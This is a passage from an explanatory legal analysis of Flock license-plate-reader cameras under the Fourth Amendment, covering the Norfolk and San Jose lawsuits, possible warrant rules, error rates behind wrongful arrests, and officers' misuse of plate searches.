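The case at the other extreme is *Commonwealth v. McCarthy*, which the highest court in Massachusetts decided in 2020. Police suspected Jason McCarthy of dealing heroin on Cape Cod, and used plate readers on the Bourne and Sagamore bridges, the only two road bridges to the Cape, to learn when his car crossed. The readings showed almost nothing about what he did on either side. The court held that this was too little to be a search, but warned that the answer would change "with enough cameras in enough locations."

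The Massachusetts judges also thought the cameras' locations matter. A camera near a home or a place of worship reveals more than one on a highway, and a network on residential side streets reveals even more. Location is a better measure than the number of cameras, since four cameras around a clinic could expose more about a person than forty on an interstate.

Norfolk's 75 camera clusters reveal less about people's movements than the planes did, but far more about a resident's routine than the cameras on the two bridges, because they cover ordinary city streets. Police chose many of the sites from crime maps, so the cameras probably reveal most about people who live in or near high-crime areas, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Neither precedent settles the case, but the reasoning in *Beautiful Struggle* favors the drivers. A judge who focuses on how little the cameras recorded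 about Schmidt on an average day could still reasonably side with the city.

### The appeal

In the appeal, No. 26-1227, the Fourth Circuit does not have to defer to Davis on the law and will look at the evidence afresh. Davis based his ruling almost entirely on how much the cameras recorded. In their opening brief of April 13, Soyfer and Frommer argue that he should have applied three considerations from *Carpenter*: whether the surveillance can reveal private habits, how cheap it is, and whether police can use it to look into the past.

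The last two factors, cost and the ability to look back, weigh against the city. Norfolk pays $2,500 a year for each camera, or about $437,500 in total. The lawyers calculate that posting an officer at every camera around the clock would take 525 recruits and cost over $32 million a year. No city would ever do that, which makes the comparison a little artificial but also helps the lawyers, because Justice Alito argued in *Jones* that people could once rely on such surveillance being too expensive. Officers can also search three weeks of past readings on anyone.

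But low cost and a searchable past cannot be enough on their own to make a camera network count as tracking, because the four cameras on the Cape Cod bridges had both. The drivers still have to show that the record reveals enough, so their case depends mostly on their experts.

The brief makes a second argument for judges who distrust the *Katz* test. The lawyers write that "search" ordinarily meant a purposeful act of investigation at the founding, and Norfolk openly uses its cameras to investigate crime. This definition would make the case simple, but it is too broad, because it also covers an officer who walks through a parking lot looking for a stolen car. The lawyers answer that the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches, and that recording everyone without suspicion resembles the general warrants of the colonial period. Courts would then have to decide whether much everyday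 police work is reasonable, which they have mostly avoided doing.

Norfolk won with the simpler argument that separate photographs of a car on public streets, with long gaps between them, do not amount to a record of someone's life. This argument has the advantage of matching what the cameras recorded about these two drivers.

On April 20, groups with very different politics filed briefs supporting the drivers. On the civil liberties side, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union jointly stressed that cities pool their readings in connected databases and keep them for inconsistent periods, according to the summary on the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* page. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wrote about combining plate readings with other data to infer who people are and what they are doing (outlined in EPIC 2026). New York University's Policing Project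 asked the court to judge the system by its capabilities (*Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*).

The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which usually fights federal regulators, and the Cato Institute (2026) represent the libertarian and conservative side. The New Civil Liberties Alliance called Norfolk's system a "digital dragnet." The coalition resembles the one in the Senate and shows that the concern is not partisan, but it gives the judges little new evidence about how much the cameras reveal.

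Davis wrote before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* in June, and all these briefs also predate the decision. That ruling probably helps the drivers, because two hours of phone data was enough for a search. The city can reply that its record, unlike Google's, has never been close to complete. *Chatrie* is back before the Fourth Circuit, where a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have argued that the geofence warrant was too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*.

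Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, could rule first. It heard argument on Flock cameras in early October, the law professor Orin Kerr said in a lecture published as Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*. Kerr expects judges to decide that using these cameras is either always a search or never one on public roads. He thinks most people want something in between, but courts will struggle to write such a rule. If the answer depended on how many cameras a town has, police could stay just under the limit.

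Davis and the Massachusetts court both tried to take that middle position, and Kerr's objection applies to both. Neither said how many cameras would be too many. A police chief in Norfolk who wanted ten more could not know whether the tenth would make the whole system unlawful. Still, a vague limit may be better than none, because police who stayed just under it would have built a smaller network than they otherwise might.

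Norfolk could also end the dispute by giving up its cameras. A local group rallied for this in October, according to WHRO's *Anti-Flock camera group rallies to push Norfolk to cancel contract* (2026), and Tokson counts more than 80 cities that have canceled or declined to renew plate-reader contracts. Because the drivers mainly want the recording to stop, the court might then have nothing to order. Baltimore had already stopped using its planes when the Fourth Circuit ruled against them, but its police still held some of the images, whereas Norfolk deletes most of its readings within three weeks.

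### Whether 120,000 cameras change the answer for one driver

The size of Flock's national network, on which Senator Hawley's argument relies, is almost irrelevant to how often the cameras record someone who rarely leaves Norfolk. For example, Flock could double its cameras in Texas without adding any readings to Schmidt's record.

Adding the rest of the region's Flock cameras raised Schmidt's count by only 11%, but it raised Arrington's by more than 160% because she lives in one city and often drives in another. Davis used the figures for Norfolk's own cameras, which makes sense if the question is whether Norfolk may operate them. But an officer who looked up Arrington would also see whatever other agencies had chosen to share. The regional count is therefore a better measure of how much police can learn about her, at least where agencies share their data.

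A camera network's national reach matters most when a driver takes a long trip. In *Kyle*, the Oklahoma case, a month-long query returned more than 50 sightings of the defendant's car across several states, according to Sanders. That is under two per day, about half the rate at which Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt, but Judge Hill still found that a search had occurred. The readings revealed a long interstate trip, which no single city's cameras could have shown, though they would have been poor evidence of where the driver shopped or worshipped.

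Hawley's examples of driving to work, school and church are all local, so whether cameras expose those routines depends on how many are near a person's home. Flock averages about one camera for every 30 square miles of the United States, but Norfolk has about three per square mile. His constitutional argument is therefore much stronger for residents of a city like Norfolk than for most drivers in the country.

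To match the 101 readings a day in *Carpenter*'s phone records, a car driven for an hour a day would have to pass a camera about every 36 seconds. At 25 miles per hour, that means a camera every quarter of a mile. Norfolk's cameras are much farther apart, but Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has said he wants "a Flock camera on every street corner," according to Soyfer and Frommer. City corners are usually less than a quarter of a mile apart.

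## Which step would need a warrant, and whose search it is

The Norfolk case was about the city recording two drivers whose plates nobody had looked up. In *Kyle*, the Oklahoma case, Judge Hill ruled on a deputy's lookup of one car. A court could decide that only one of these acts is a search. Senators can object to Flock's network as a whole, and Congress can regulate it that way, but a judge has to identify the act that needed a warrant and decide whether the government carried it out.

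### Two lawsuits over San Jose's cameras

San Jose, California, has 474 Flock cameras, nearly as many per square mile as Norfolk. Two groups of plaintiffs have sued the city, and they object to different steps.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the ACLU of Northern California filed the first suit in state court in November 2025 on behalf of an immigrant services group and the California chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR). They asked the court to stop police from searching the stored readings without a warrant, under the California Constitution's privacy guarantee and its ban on unreasonable searches, but did not challenge the cameras themselves. San Jose police logged more than 261,000 searches in a little over a year, according to EFF. The city kept readings for a year when the suit was filed, but its council cut the period to 30 days in March 2026, CAIR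 reported.

The city responded with a demurrer, a motion arguing that the plaintiffs would have no legal claim even if all their facts were true. It compared its network to ordinary surveillance cameras, and Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj agreed in a tentative ruling in August, according to KTVU's *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit*. He dismissed the case on October 2, following a California appeals court's finding that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy when driving on public streets (Menconi, 2026, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*). In *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, the plaintiffs' lawyers Nishar and Crocker (2026) objected that he had ignored the Supreme Court's rulings on aggregated data. By late November the groups were appealing, according to Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal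 San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026).

Because El-Hajj ruled on a demurrer, nobody had to prove how much the cameras record. Judge Davis refused to dismiss the Norfolk case at the same stage and ruled for the city only after seeing months of readings. If the California appeals court thinks the number of cameras matters, it will probably have to send the case back for evidence.

The Institute for Justice filed the second suit in federal court on April 15, 2026, for three residents who want to represent every San Jose driver the cameras have photographed since April 2025. The suit relies on the Fourth Amendment and challenges the recording and storage as well as the lookups. The Institute for Justice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleges that the cameras took more than 360 million photographs in 2024 and that officials across California searched the city's data nearly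 2.5 million times between July 1 and December 9, 2025, or more than 15,000 times a day. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Tan v. City of San Jose* listed no ruling as of June 1, and in October Menconi described the case as still pending.

### Photographing and storing every car

Taking a single photograph of a passing car is the hardest step to call a search, because an officer at the curb would see about the same thing. The Institute for Justice responds that nobody would expect police to stand at nearly 500 locations, day and night, writing down every car. That is true, but the objection is mostly to the record, and it would be much weaker if the city deleted each picture immediately.

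The argument is stronger when a camera points at a home. A camera in Arkansas photographed a family's driveway and part of their front yard whenever a car drove by, until the city agreed to move it, according to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access to* (2025).

If taking the photographs required a warrant, cities could hardly run fixed plate readers. Police would need probable cause, but San Jose's cameras photograph about a million cars a day, nearly all driven by people who aren't suspected of a crime. A judge might still approve a single camera outside a suspected drug house.

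Storage is harder to classify. An officer at the curb soon forgets most of the cars that pass, but a database keeps a record of every one, and without it nobody could look up where a car had been. But police learn nothing from a reading that the system deletes before anyone opens it. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the search occurred when police obtained records from a company, and the Court did not treat the company's own record-keeping as a search.

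Under San Jose's contract with Flock, the readings belong to the city from the start, so its police do not have to obtain them from anyone. Flock presents customer ownership as a protection for drivers, and the contract limits what the company may disclose. But ownership also makes storing the readings a government act. Drivers can argue that the government acquires a record of their movements as the cameras create it, while the city can argue that an officer who later opens the city's files acquires nothing new.

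A court could avoid this problem by treating access as the search. The Fourth Circuit partly did so in the Baltimore case. It held that "accessing its data is a search," but also found that flying the planes without a warrant was unconstitutional.

The federal plaintiffs want San Jose to delete readings within 24 hours unless police have a warrant or an exception applies. Alternatively, they would let the city keep the readings if nobody could open one more than 24 hours old without a warrant. The second option would hinder police much less. If a woman reported on Friday that a driver had attacked her on Monday, a detective could still get a warrant for Monday's readings, which the city would already have deleted under the first option. But if the city keeps the readings, hackers could steal them or a later government could loosen the rules.

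### Hot-list alerts

The City of San José's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants' Demurrer to Complaint* (2026) opens its argument for dismissal by describing how police "scan in real time for matches." Real-time matching is the easiest use to defend because the system compares a plate with a list, much as the officer in *Ellison* did by hand, and an alert need not reveal where the car was last week. According to the federal complaint, about a quarter of one percent of San Jose's photographs in 2024 triggered an alert, which works out to around 900,000 alerts.

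Police check everyone's plates to find those few cars, and drivers can object to that. A driver whose plate matches nothing loses very little privacy from the comparison itself, and more if the reading is kept afterward.

An alert is more intrusive when an officer adds a suspect's plate to a list in order to follow the car. If police get a notice each time the car passes any of 474 cameras, they are tracking it as it moves, though with gaps. A long-running alert on one person's car could also be a search under the reasoning of the five justices in *Jones* who objected to long-term tracking.

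A warrant rule would make little difference for most stolen cars, since the owner wants police to find the car, or for people with outstanding arrest warrants, since a judge has already approved the arrest. To follow a suspect for weeks, police would need something like the warrant they now get for a GPS tracker, with an end date for the tracking.

### Looking up one plate

The argument for calling a step a search is strongest for the historical query of one plate, because someone in the government deliberately examines one person's past movements, as the agents did in *Carpenter*. Smalley quoted Hill as objecting that officers could "indiscriminately and passively catalog your whereabouts" for weeks and consult the record whenever they liked.

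The best reply is that police are consulting their own lawful records, and in most cases those records show only scattered sightings. Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the federal court in northern Ohio called the issue "close and difficult" in his *Opinion and Order* in *United States v. Sturdivant*, a robbery case.

To get a warrant, an officer would have to show probable cause to believe that the readings contained evidence of a crime, and the judge could limit the dates. A detective who had a getaway car's plate number from a witness could usually show probable cause, but the deputy in *Kyle*, whose only basis for suspicion was a California plate, could not have.

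Police would also have to run far fewer queries. According to the federal complaint, San Jose's own employees searched the database more than 130,000 times in a little over five months, or about 800 times a day. The county's judges could hardly consider that many warrant applications. Some of the lost queries would be idle or abusive, but others would be useful early in a case, when officers are trying to develop a lead and don't yet have probable cause.

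The San Jose plaintiffs propose a one-day grace period, which would preserve many of those early queries. This compromise is sensible but hard to derive from *Chatrie*, in which obtaining two hours of phone data counted as a search. The plaintiffs could answer that a court may order less than the Constitution would allow.

### Searching without a plate number

According to the federal complaint, an officer without a plate number can search by features such as roof racks, upload a picture, or type a phrase such as "Bobcat skid steer on trailer." The results may include many cars, with only one or two sightings of each. The aggregation argument is weak here because the officer does not learn any driver's routine. The search is similar to a detective asking shopkeepers whether they saw a white van.

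*Chatrie* gives drivers a better argument, because the police there also examined everyone in an area to find a suspect. But a court might not extend the ruling to single sightings of cars.

Flock also offers convoy analysis, which finds vehicles that repeatedly appear near a chosen car, and multi-geo search, which lists vehicles seen at several chosen places. The Institute for Justice alleges that San Jose's audit records show city employees have used both. Police could use multi-geo search to look for vehicles seen near five burglaries, but they could also use it to find people who had attended three protests. The case for Fourth Amendment protection is stronger for these searches because they reveal patterns and associations.

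A warrant for a description search would have to specify the vehicle, the place and the time. Justice Jackson's opinion in *Chatrie* suggests that if the search returned 12 white vans, police would also have to go back to the judge before pulling a month of readings on any of them.

Some judges might not allow the wider searches even with a warrant. Smalley reported that a federal judge in Mississippi held in August that "tower dumps" are unconstitutional general warrants. Tower dumps give police the records of every phone that connected to a cell tower during a given period. The same reasoning could rule out a request for every car that passed a camera. A request for one unusual vehicle would be easier to justify, although the software still has to check everyone's readings to find it.

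### Searching other agencies' readings

According to figures in the federal complaint, San Jose's own employees ran only about 5% of the 2.5 million searches that covered the city's data in late 2025. Nearly 300 other Flock customers also had access. Many of their searches were probably broad and happened to include San Jose, so the total does not mean that officers examined San Jose drivers 2.5 million times.

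Police have a good argument that an agency may share evidence it already holds lawfully. In *Jabara v. Webster* (1982), the Sixth Circuit held that the National Security Agency did not violate the Fourth Amendment by giving the FBI summaries of messages it had intercepted. The court assumed that the agency had acquired the messages lawfully. If a city's own officers may consult its plate readings without a warrant, it is hard to see why an officer from the next town would need one.

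Drivers can reply that pooling revealed the interstate journey in *Kyle*. If a historical query is a search, each officer who runs one needs legal authority for it, whoever owns the cameras. If the original recording was unlawful, sharing it does not fix the problem. Federal prosecutors could once use evidence that state police had seized illegally, as long as federal agents had taken no part, but the Supreme Court ended this practice in *Elkins v. United States* (1960).

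A federal warrant rule would therefore make it less important which agency an officer worked for. At present, an agency's access to another's plate data depends mainly on contracts and state law. California, for example, prohibits its agencies from sharing plate data with agencies in other states. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Moore v. City and County of San Francisco*, a San Francisco driver sued the city over such sharing in December 2025, under both state law and the Fourth Amendment.

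### Whether Flock runs a national database

Reporters and Hawley's office have publicized only the parts of Garrett Langley's letter about searches for people and support for federal rules, which do not show how sharing works. But even the lawyers suing San Jose describe the statewide and nationwide databases as ones customers "opt into," which supports Colwell's account that sharing is optional. Customers can instead share only within a set distance or with agencies they choose.

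The lawyers add that a customer who limits sharing also gets less data from others. This gives police a strong reason to turn sharing on. Hawley's phrase "national database" accurately describes the pool that participating agencies create, and the Tulsa County deputy got readings from several states. The phrase is wrong if it means that every officer can search every Flock camera. For example, if California agencies were obeying state law, the deputy should not have had access to San Jose's readings.

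Customers may not always control who has access to their data. Mountain View, near San Jose, ended its contract after local police discovered that Flock had given federal agencies access without the city's authorization, KTVU reported. Flock told the station that it does not share data with federal authorities. But in August 2025, the company paused a previously undisclosed pilot program with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, according to the Institute for Justice.

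The federal complaint alleges that California agencies searched San Jose's data on behalf of federal agencies in 20 cases, and that more than a dozen other searches named immigration agencies. Whether a state or federal officer runs the search makes little difference under the Fourth Amendment, since both work for the government, but it can matter a great deal under a state law that restricts sharing.

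### When a private camera counts as the government's

Although Flock is a private company, a court would probably treat the recording by San Jose's cameras as government action, which the Fourth Amendment covers, because the city pays for the cameras, its police choose the locations, and the contract gives the city the data. The drivers in Norfolk and San Jose have therefore sued the cities. Ten plaintiffs have separately sued Flock in federal court in Oakland, in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). To win a Fourth Amendment claim against the company, a plaintiff would have to show that it had acted for the government.

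A homeowners' association or a shop that installs a camera for its own purposes is in a different position, but that may change if officials are heavily involved. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated private railroads' drug tests as government searches even when federal rules allowed but did not require them, because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing, encouraged it and shown that it wanted the results.

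According to the federal complaint, Flock tells police that they can easily expand their networks for free by persuading local businesses to buy cameras. General encouragement like this may not be enough to show that a shop was acting for the police. Drivers would have a much better case if police picked the corner, asked the shop to put a camera there and received every reading automatically.

The Supreme Court has treated officers' review of privately obtained material as a search. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a carrier delivered boxes of film to the wrong company. Employees opened them and called the FBI, whose agents watched the films without a warrant. The Court overturned the convictions because the agents had gone beyond what the employees had seen. By analogy, a shop manager may hand police a picture of a thief's car, but an officer who logs in and reviews a month of plate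 readings the manager never looked at goes further.

The analogy is imperfect because the films belonged to someone else, while the shop owns its pictures and can agree to share them. Police therefore have a good argument that the owner's consent is enough. But phone companies own their records too, and *Carpenter* still protected the customer. The government had compelled those companies with a court order, so the ruling does not clearly settle what happens when an owner volunteers the data. If consent were always enough, police could avoid much of a warrant rule by relying on private cameras.

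### Exceptions to a warrant rule

A warrant requirement would not make police wait for a judge in every emergency. In *Carpenter*, the Court said officers could still get phone records without a warrant when they urgently needed to pursue a fleeing suspect, protect someone from imminent harm or prevent the destruction of evidence, as in bomb threats, shootings and child abductions. Using plate readers to find a kidnapper's car would easily fit this exception.

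The hit-and-run in Pinal County, Arizona, is less clear. In the first hour, deputies could say that they were pursuing a fleeing driver who might hide or repair the car, but they probably could not say so a week later. Courts also consider how quickly police could have reached a judge. Chief Justice Roberts noted in *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013) that judges in one Kansas county had approved emailed warrant requests in less than 15 minutes. An officer still needs probable cause to get a warrant, however quickly a judge can respond.

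Consent would cover other cases, such as when someone whose car has been stolen asks police to look up its movements. The thief would have little basis to object. Police may also search a car itself without a warrant if they have probable cause, partly because someone could drive it away before a judge acts. That reasoning applies poorly to stored readings, which stay in the database until the system deletes them. Police could ask Flock to preserve the relevant ones while they applied for a warrant.

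### The good-faith rule and other limits on remedies

A defendant can show that a search was unconstitutional and still be convicted. Courts often exclude evidence that police obtained unconstitutionally, mainly to discourage future violations. Under the good-faith rule, however, they usually admit it if officers reasonably relied on a warrant, a statute or a binding court decision that later proved invalid. After the Supreme Court ruled for Timothy Carpenter, the Sixth Circuit upheld his convictions in 2019 because the agents had relied on the Stored Communications Act.

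Prosecutors could make a similar argument about plate readers in states whose laws authorize them. They could also cite earlier rulings that queries are not searches, but only a decision that bound the officers' own courts would clearly qualify. This protection would largely end for new queries once the Supreme Court or the relevant appeals court required a warrant. The rule did not help the government in *Kyle*, where Hill excluded the evidence. MacLean and Zwillinger reported that she also found the deputy had unlawfully prolonged the traffic stop, and a higher court might uphold her decision on that ground without ruling on Flock.

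The good-faith rule can also cover mistakes in databases. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers in one Alabama county arrested a man because a neighboring county's records wrongly listed an active warrant for him. The Supreme Court admitted the drugs and gun they found because the error was isolated negligence. Evidence found through an outdated hot list could be admitted for the same reason, although the Court suggested that evidence might be excluded if the record-keeping was reckless or the errors were repeated.

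Excluding evidence does not help a driver whom police look up but never charge. Such a driver can sue, but may never learn about the query. Officers are generally immune from damages unless the law was already clear, and a city is liable only for its own policies or customs. The San Jose plaintiffs therefore challenge the city's policy, and they ask for only $1 each in damages. They mainly want an order changing how the city handles the readings, and the good-faith rule does not prevent a court from granting one.

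## Wrongful arrests, stalking by officers and tracking by belief

To illustrate their privacy argument, the senators mostly cited people whom police had harmed or might harm. An innocent woman went to jail, officers looked up their girlfriends' cars, and a Texas officer searched the country for a woman who had had an abortion. These cases are good reasons to worry about the cameras, but they raise different constitutional claims, and several have little to do with location privacy.

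### The arrest of Lindsey Isaacs

On the night of October 4, 2025, a crash on Interstate 4 near DeBary, Florida, killed a motorcyclist and a married couple. Witnesses described a maroon Dodge Durango and remembered part of its plate number, according to Tech Times UK's *Police Used Flock Camera Footage to Jail Innocent Woman for 13 Days* (2026). Investigators also found red or maroon paint on another car in the crash.

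A Flock camera about three miles west of the crash scene photographed Lindsey Isaacs's black Durango heading east at 9:51 p.m. The crash happened at about 9:53. Investigators built their case around that reading and impounded her car. Isaacs says she had asked them where the damage was, because she could not see any.

In April 2026, prosecutors charged her with eight felonies, including three counts of vehicular homicide. Tech Times UK reported that she had to surrender on April 17, while Figueroa reported that police arrested her at home. Isaacs told the senators that she spent three days in solitary confinement and ten more in another maximum-security unit.

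A more specialized Florida Highway Patrol team later examined Isaacs's Durango and found no damage consistent with a collision. It also found that the first investigators had ignored evidence and skipped steps, according to WFTV's *Woman cleared of charges in deadly I-4 crash demands jury trial* (2026). Prosecutors dropped all eight charges on May 22, five weeks after she learned of them. Police then arrested another woman, who has not been convicted. Prosecutors allege that she was driving a maroon Durango.

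Hawley's August letter to Flock mentions the case under "errors and false positives," but the camera had read the plate correctly. Flock notes that Isaacs's lawsuit calls the reading "exculpatory." That may overstate what the reading proves by itself, because although a car would have to average 90 miles per hour to cover three miles in two minutes, the times are rounded and a reckless driver might have managed it. The color of her car and its undamaged bodywork were much better evidence that police had the wrong Durango.

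Isaacs called the cameras "dangerous" in her testimony, according to WFTV's *Lindsey Isaacs calls license plate readers dangerous at Senate subcommittee* (2026). When a reporter asked whether she blamed the cameras or the way police interpreted the footage, she blamed the police. She is suing two Highway Patrol sergeants.

Those answers are compatible, because a camera can help police settle on the wrong person too early. In a brief supporting the Norfolk drivers, the Innocence Project (2026) cited a similar case in Detroit. Witnesses to a drive-by shooting described a Dodge Charger, and a plate reader two miles away photographed one belonging to Isoke Robinson. Police handcuffed her and kept her car for three weeks, although it had fog lights and the car in the shooting did not.

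### What Hawley's two error figures count

Hawley wrote that the Los Angeles police dropped their Flock contract after an audit showed officers had stopped, in two months, 161 vehicles wrongly flagged as stolen. The number comes from the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), which covered August and September 2025. Hawley's description is wrong or unsupported in several ways.

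The 161 alerts came from cameras that Axon, a Flock competitor, had installed inside police cars. The cameras had read the plates correctly, but officers found that the vehicles were not stolen. The inspector general suggested that late updates could keep a plate on a hot list after police had recovered the car. The inspector general did not report that officers stopped all 161 vehicles, and warned that the review's data on what officers did were incomplete.

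Press reports seem to have spread the mistake. 404 Media ran its report under a headline about police regularly pulling over innocent people. The Record's *LAPD sidelines relationship with license-plate reader company Flock Safety*, citing 404 Media, attributed the wrong identifications to Flock. The department searches Axon's readings through Flock's software, which may have caused some of the confusion.

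The department announced on July 11 that it would not renew the contract, amid a dispute over who controlled the data. Days later, however, police officials said they were negotiating a new one, according to Los Angeles City Council District 13.

Another published figure, that a third of the alerts were wrong, is also unreliable. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?*, the news site Futurism compared the 161 alerts with the 337 that led police to stolen vehicles, and got an error rate of 32.3%. That calculation leaves out more than 4,500 alerts for which officers recorded no action, and the review doesn't show how many of those cars were stolen.

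The other figure in Hawley's letter is better supported. The Roseville Police Department, near Sacramento, California, found that 1,011 of 1,427 alerts (71%) from Flock cameras in 2023 and 2024 were misreads, according to Carscoops (2026). The software repeatedly mistook one innocent driver's plate for a stolen car's because it read a 9 as an 8. Flock blames older hardware and the city's decision to mount the cameras higher and farther from traffic than the company recommends.

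The 71% figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of all plates that the cameras misread. False alerts can easily outnumber correct ones when few of the passing cars are wanted. Suppose the cameras photograph 100,000 cars, ten of which are on a hot list, and the software catches all ten. If it also mistakes 25 other plates for listed ones, 71% of its alerts will be wrong, even though it has wrongly flagged only one innocent car in 4,000.

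Roseville police say none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest, because a dispatcher checks the image and an officer must then confirm the plate on the car. Other departments have been less careful. In Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, police stopped Brandon Upchurch after Flock misread his plate, and an officer set a dog on him. The bites left him unable to do his job as a forklift driver, and he later lost his home, according to the Innocence Project. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) recounts how officers in Sherwood, Arkansas, held a couple at gunpoint after another Flock misread, while their six-week-old baby sat in the back of the car.

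### Which rights a wrongful arrest violates

An arrest is a seizure, so the Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for it. A wrongful stop or arrest can therefore violate the amendment even if reading the plate and looking it up were not searches.

In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), officers handcuffed Denise Green at gunpoint after a plate reader mistook a 3 for a 7. They had not compared her plate with the alert first. The Ninth Circuit let her lawsuit proceed. According to the Innocence Project, the court reasoned that an unconfirmed hit could not give police even reasonable suspicion. Flock could accept that ruling and still argue that running a plate doesn't require a warrant.

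Police may lawfully arrest an innocent person if the facts they know amount to probable cause. Linnie McCollan spent several days in a Texas jail because his brother had used his name. In *Baker v. McCollan* (1979), the Supreme Court rejected his claim that this violated due process, the government's duty to use fair procedures before it takes someone's life, liberty or property. The Court wrote that the Constitution "does not guarantee that only the guilty will be arrested," but that holding someone for longer despite repeated protests of innocence might violate due process.

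Isaacs has a better case than McCollan if her allegations are true. Her lawsuit accuses the sergeants of testifying that her car was damaged when it was not. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), police cannot rely on a warrant obtained through deliberate or reckless falsehoods if the remaining facts do not show probable cause. But she could make the same claim if a gas station's camera had recorded her car.

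A warrant rule for historical queries probably would not have kept her out of jail. Three people were dead and witnesses had described a Durango, so a judge would likely have approved a query for Durangos near the scene. The police erred in how they used the result. In Roseville and Toledo, the mistakes began with hot-list alerts, which are the easiest use of plate readers to defend as not being a search. Such errors are therefore a much better argument for requiring officers to check plates and other evidence than for requiring warrants.

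The presumption of innocence, which Hawley also invoked, would have helped Isaacs mainly at trial. In *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), the Supreme Court said the presumption does not determine a prisoner's rights before trial, although due process forbids jailers to punish someone who has not been convicted. Her days in solitary confinement might count as such punishment, but the claim would be against the jail.

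The Innocence Project argues that Norfolk's cameras, which it says are concentrated in majority-Black areas, erode the presumption of innocence for everyone who lives there. This is a serious complaint about unequal policing, but as a legal claim it fits better under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. To win such a claim, residents would generally have to prove that the city chose the camera sites because of race, not just that the burden fell unequally.

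### Officers who looked up people they knew

Milwaukee prosecutors allege that a police officer searched for his girlfriend's plate 124 times and her former boyfriend's 55 times, according to the letter published by Senator Josh Hawley's office. In Hawley's home state, the St. Charles County police canceled their Flock contract in August 2026 after an audit found that an employee had run searches for personal reasons. Hawley calls the employee a civilian. KBIA's *Sen. Hawley launches investigation into Flock Safety data usage* calls the employee a police officer, which is probably a mistake because the article is summarizing Hawley's letter.

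The cases offer mixed evidence on whether audits work. Hawley stresses that a private citizen caught the Milwaukee officer. The audit in St. Charles County worked as intended, but it found the searches only after someone had run them.

Nobody has a reliable national count of these abuses. One version of the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) gives a total of more than 100 incidents, and another gives more than 200. Both totals mix stalking with wrongful stops and other misconduct, and the group is suing two cities over their cameras, so it has a reason to look for bad cases. Known cases are few compared with the number of searches (San Jose's employees alone ran about 800 a day), but an officer who misuses the system is hard to catch if he enters a plausible reason for the search.

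Misuse does not by itself show that a lookup is a search. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that an officer's hidden motive does not make a traffic stop unreasonable if the officer has probable cause. By similar reasoning, if a detective's lookup would not be a search, the same lookup by a jealous officer would not be one either. The Milwaukee officer may have committed a crime and broken department rules without violating the Fourth Amendment.

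If a query is a search, police need legal authority to run one, even for an honest investigation, and the jealous officer plainly had none. A warrant requirement would then also prevent much of the misuse, because no judge would approve 124 lookups of a girlfriend. Some officers would still break the rule unless the software required proof of a judge's approval before running a query.

An officer is unlikely to look up the same plate 124 times unless he expects to learn something about where its owner has been. SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* reports that a police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, searched an ex-girlfriend's plate 164 times. Such cases modestly support the aggregation argument, but without the search results, nobody can say how much the officers learned.

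### Abortion patients, gun owners and immigrants

At the September hearing, Booker and Hawley raised the tracking of abortion patients and gun-show visitors. Chad Marlow of the ACLU said that police could easily use the cameras to find people seeking abortions. He added that the two groups "are part of the same community" when it comes to mass surveillance, and that someone would eventually give in to the temptation. Justice Kagan had used the same two examples in *Chatrie* three months earlier.

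On May 9, 2025, a Johnson County, Texas, sheriff's officer ran a nationwide Flock search, giving the reason as "had an abortion, search for female." The search reportedly covered more than 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal, according to a letter two House Democrats sent to Flock (Office of Representative Krishnamoorthi, 2025).

Flock and the sheriff said the search was for a missing person. *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (Cushing, 2026) links to a later Techdirt article, which reported that it was an abortion investigation. The officer's stated reason fits the second account better, though police could have been both investigating the woman and worried about her. The difference matters legally because the emergency exception could cover a search for someone in danger but not an ordinary investigation. Texas's abortion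 bans also exempt the pregnant woman, so a warrant would have required evidence that someone else had committed a crime.

The Texas officer's search included readings from the police department in Mount Prospect, Illinois. The department called the search "misuse" and left the national lookup program. It had opted in, but said it had not known that this would let other agencies search its data without a separate agreement. Flock's point that sharing is optional is weaker if its customers do not understand what they are opting into.

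The House letter also cites roughly 4,000 immigration-related searches, with reasons such as "ice fugitive," in logs that 404 Media obtained. In Richmond, Virginia, police granted access for work on violent crime, and an analyst at the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives used it to run immigration queries. The Richmond police said they would have refused access for that purpose, and they blocked federal agencies from using their system for immigration enforcement.

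Flock's policies prohibited federal agencies from using the data for immigration enforcement, according to the letter. But Garrett Langley, the company's chief executive, has written that giving Immigration and Customs Enforcement access is a local decision, "not Flock's decision," as quoted in *Flock haters cross political divides to remove error-prone cameras*.

Requiring warrants for historical queries could restrict immigration searches more than most police work. Being in the country unlawfully is not by itself a crime, as the House letter notes, so an officer who knew nothing more would struggle to show probable cause. However, illegal entry and returning without permission after deportation are crimes.

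### Church and the First Amendment

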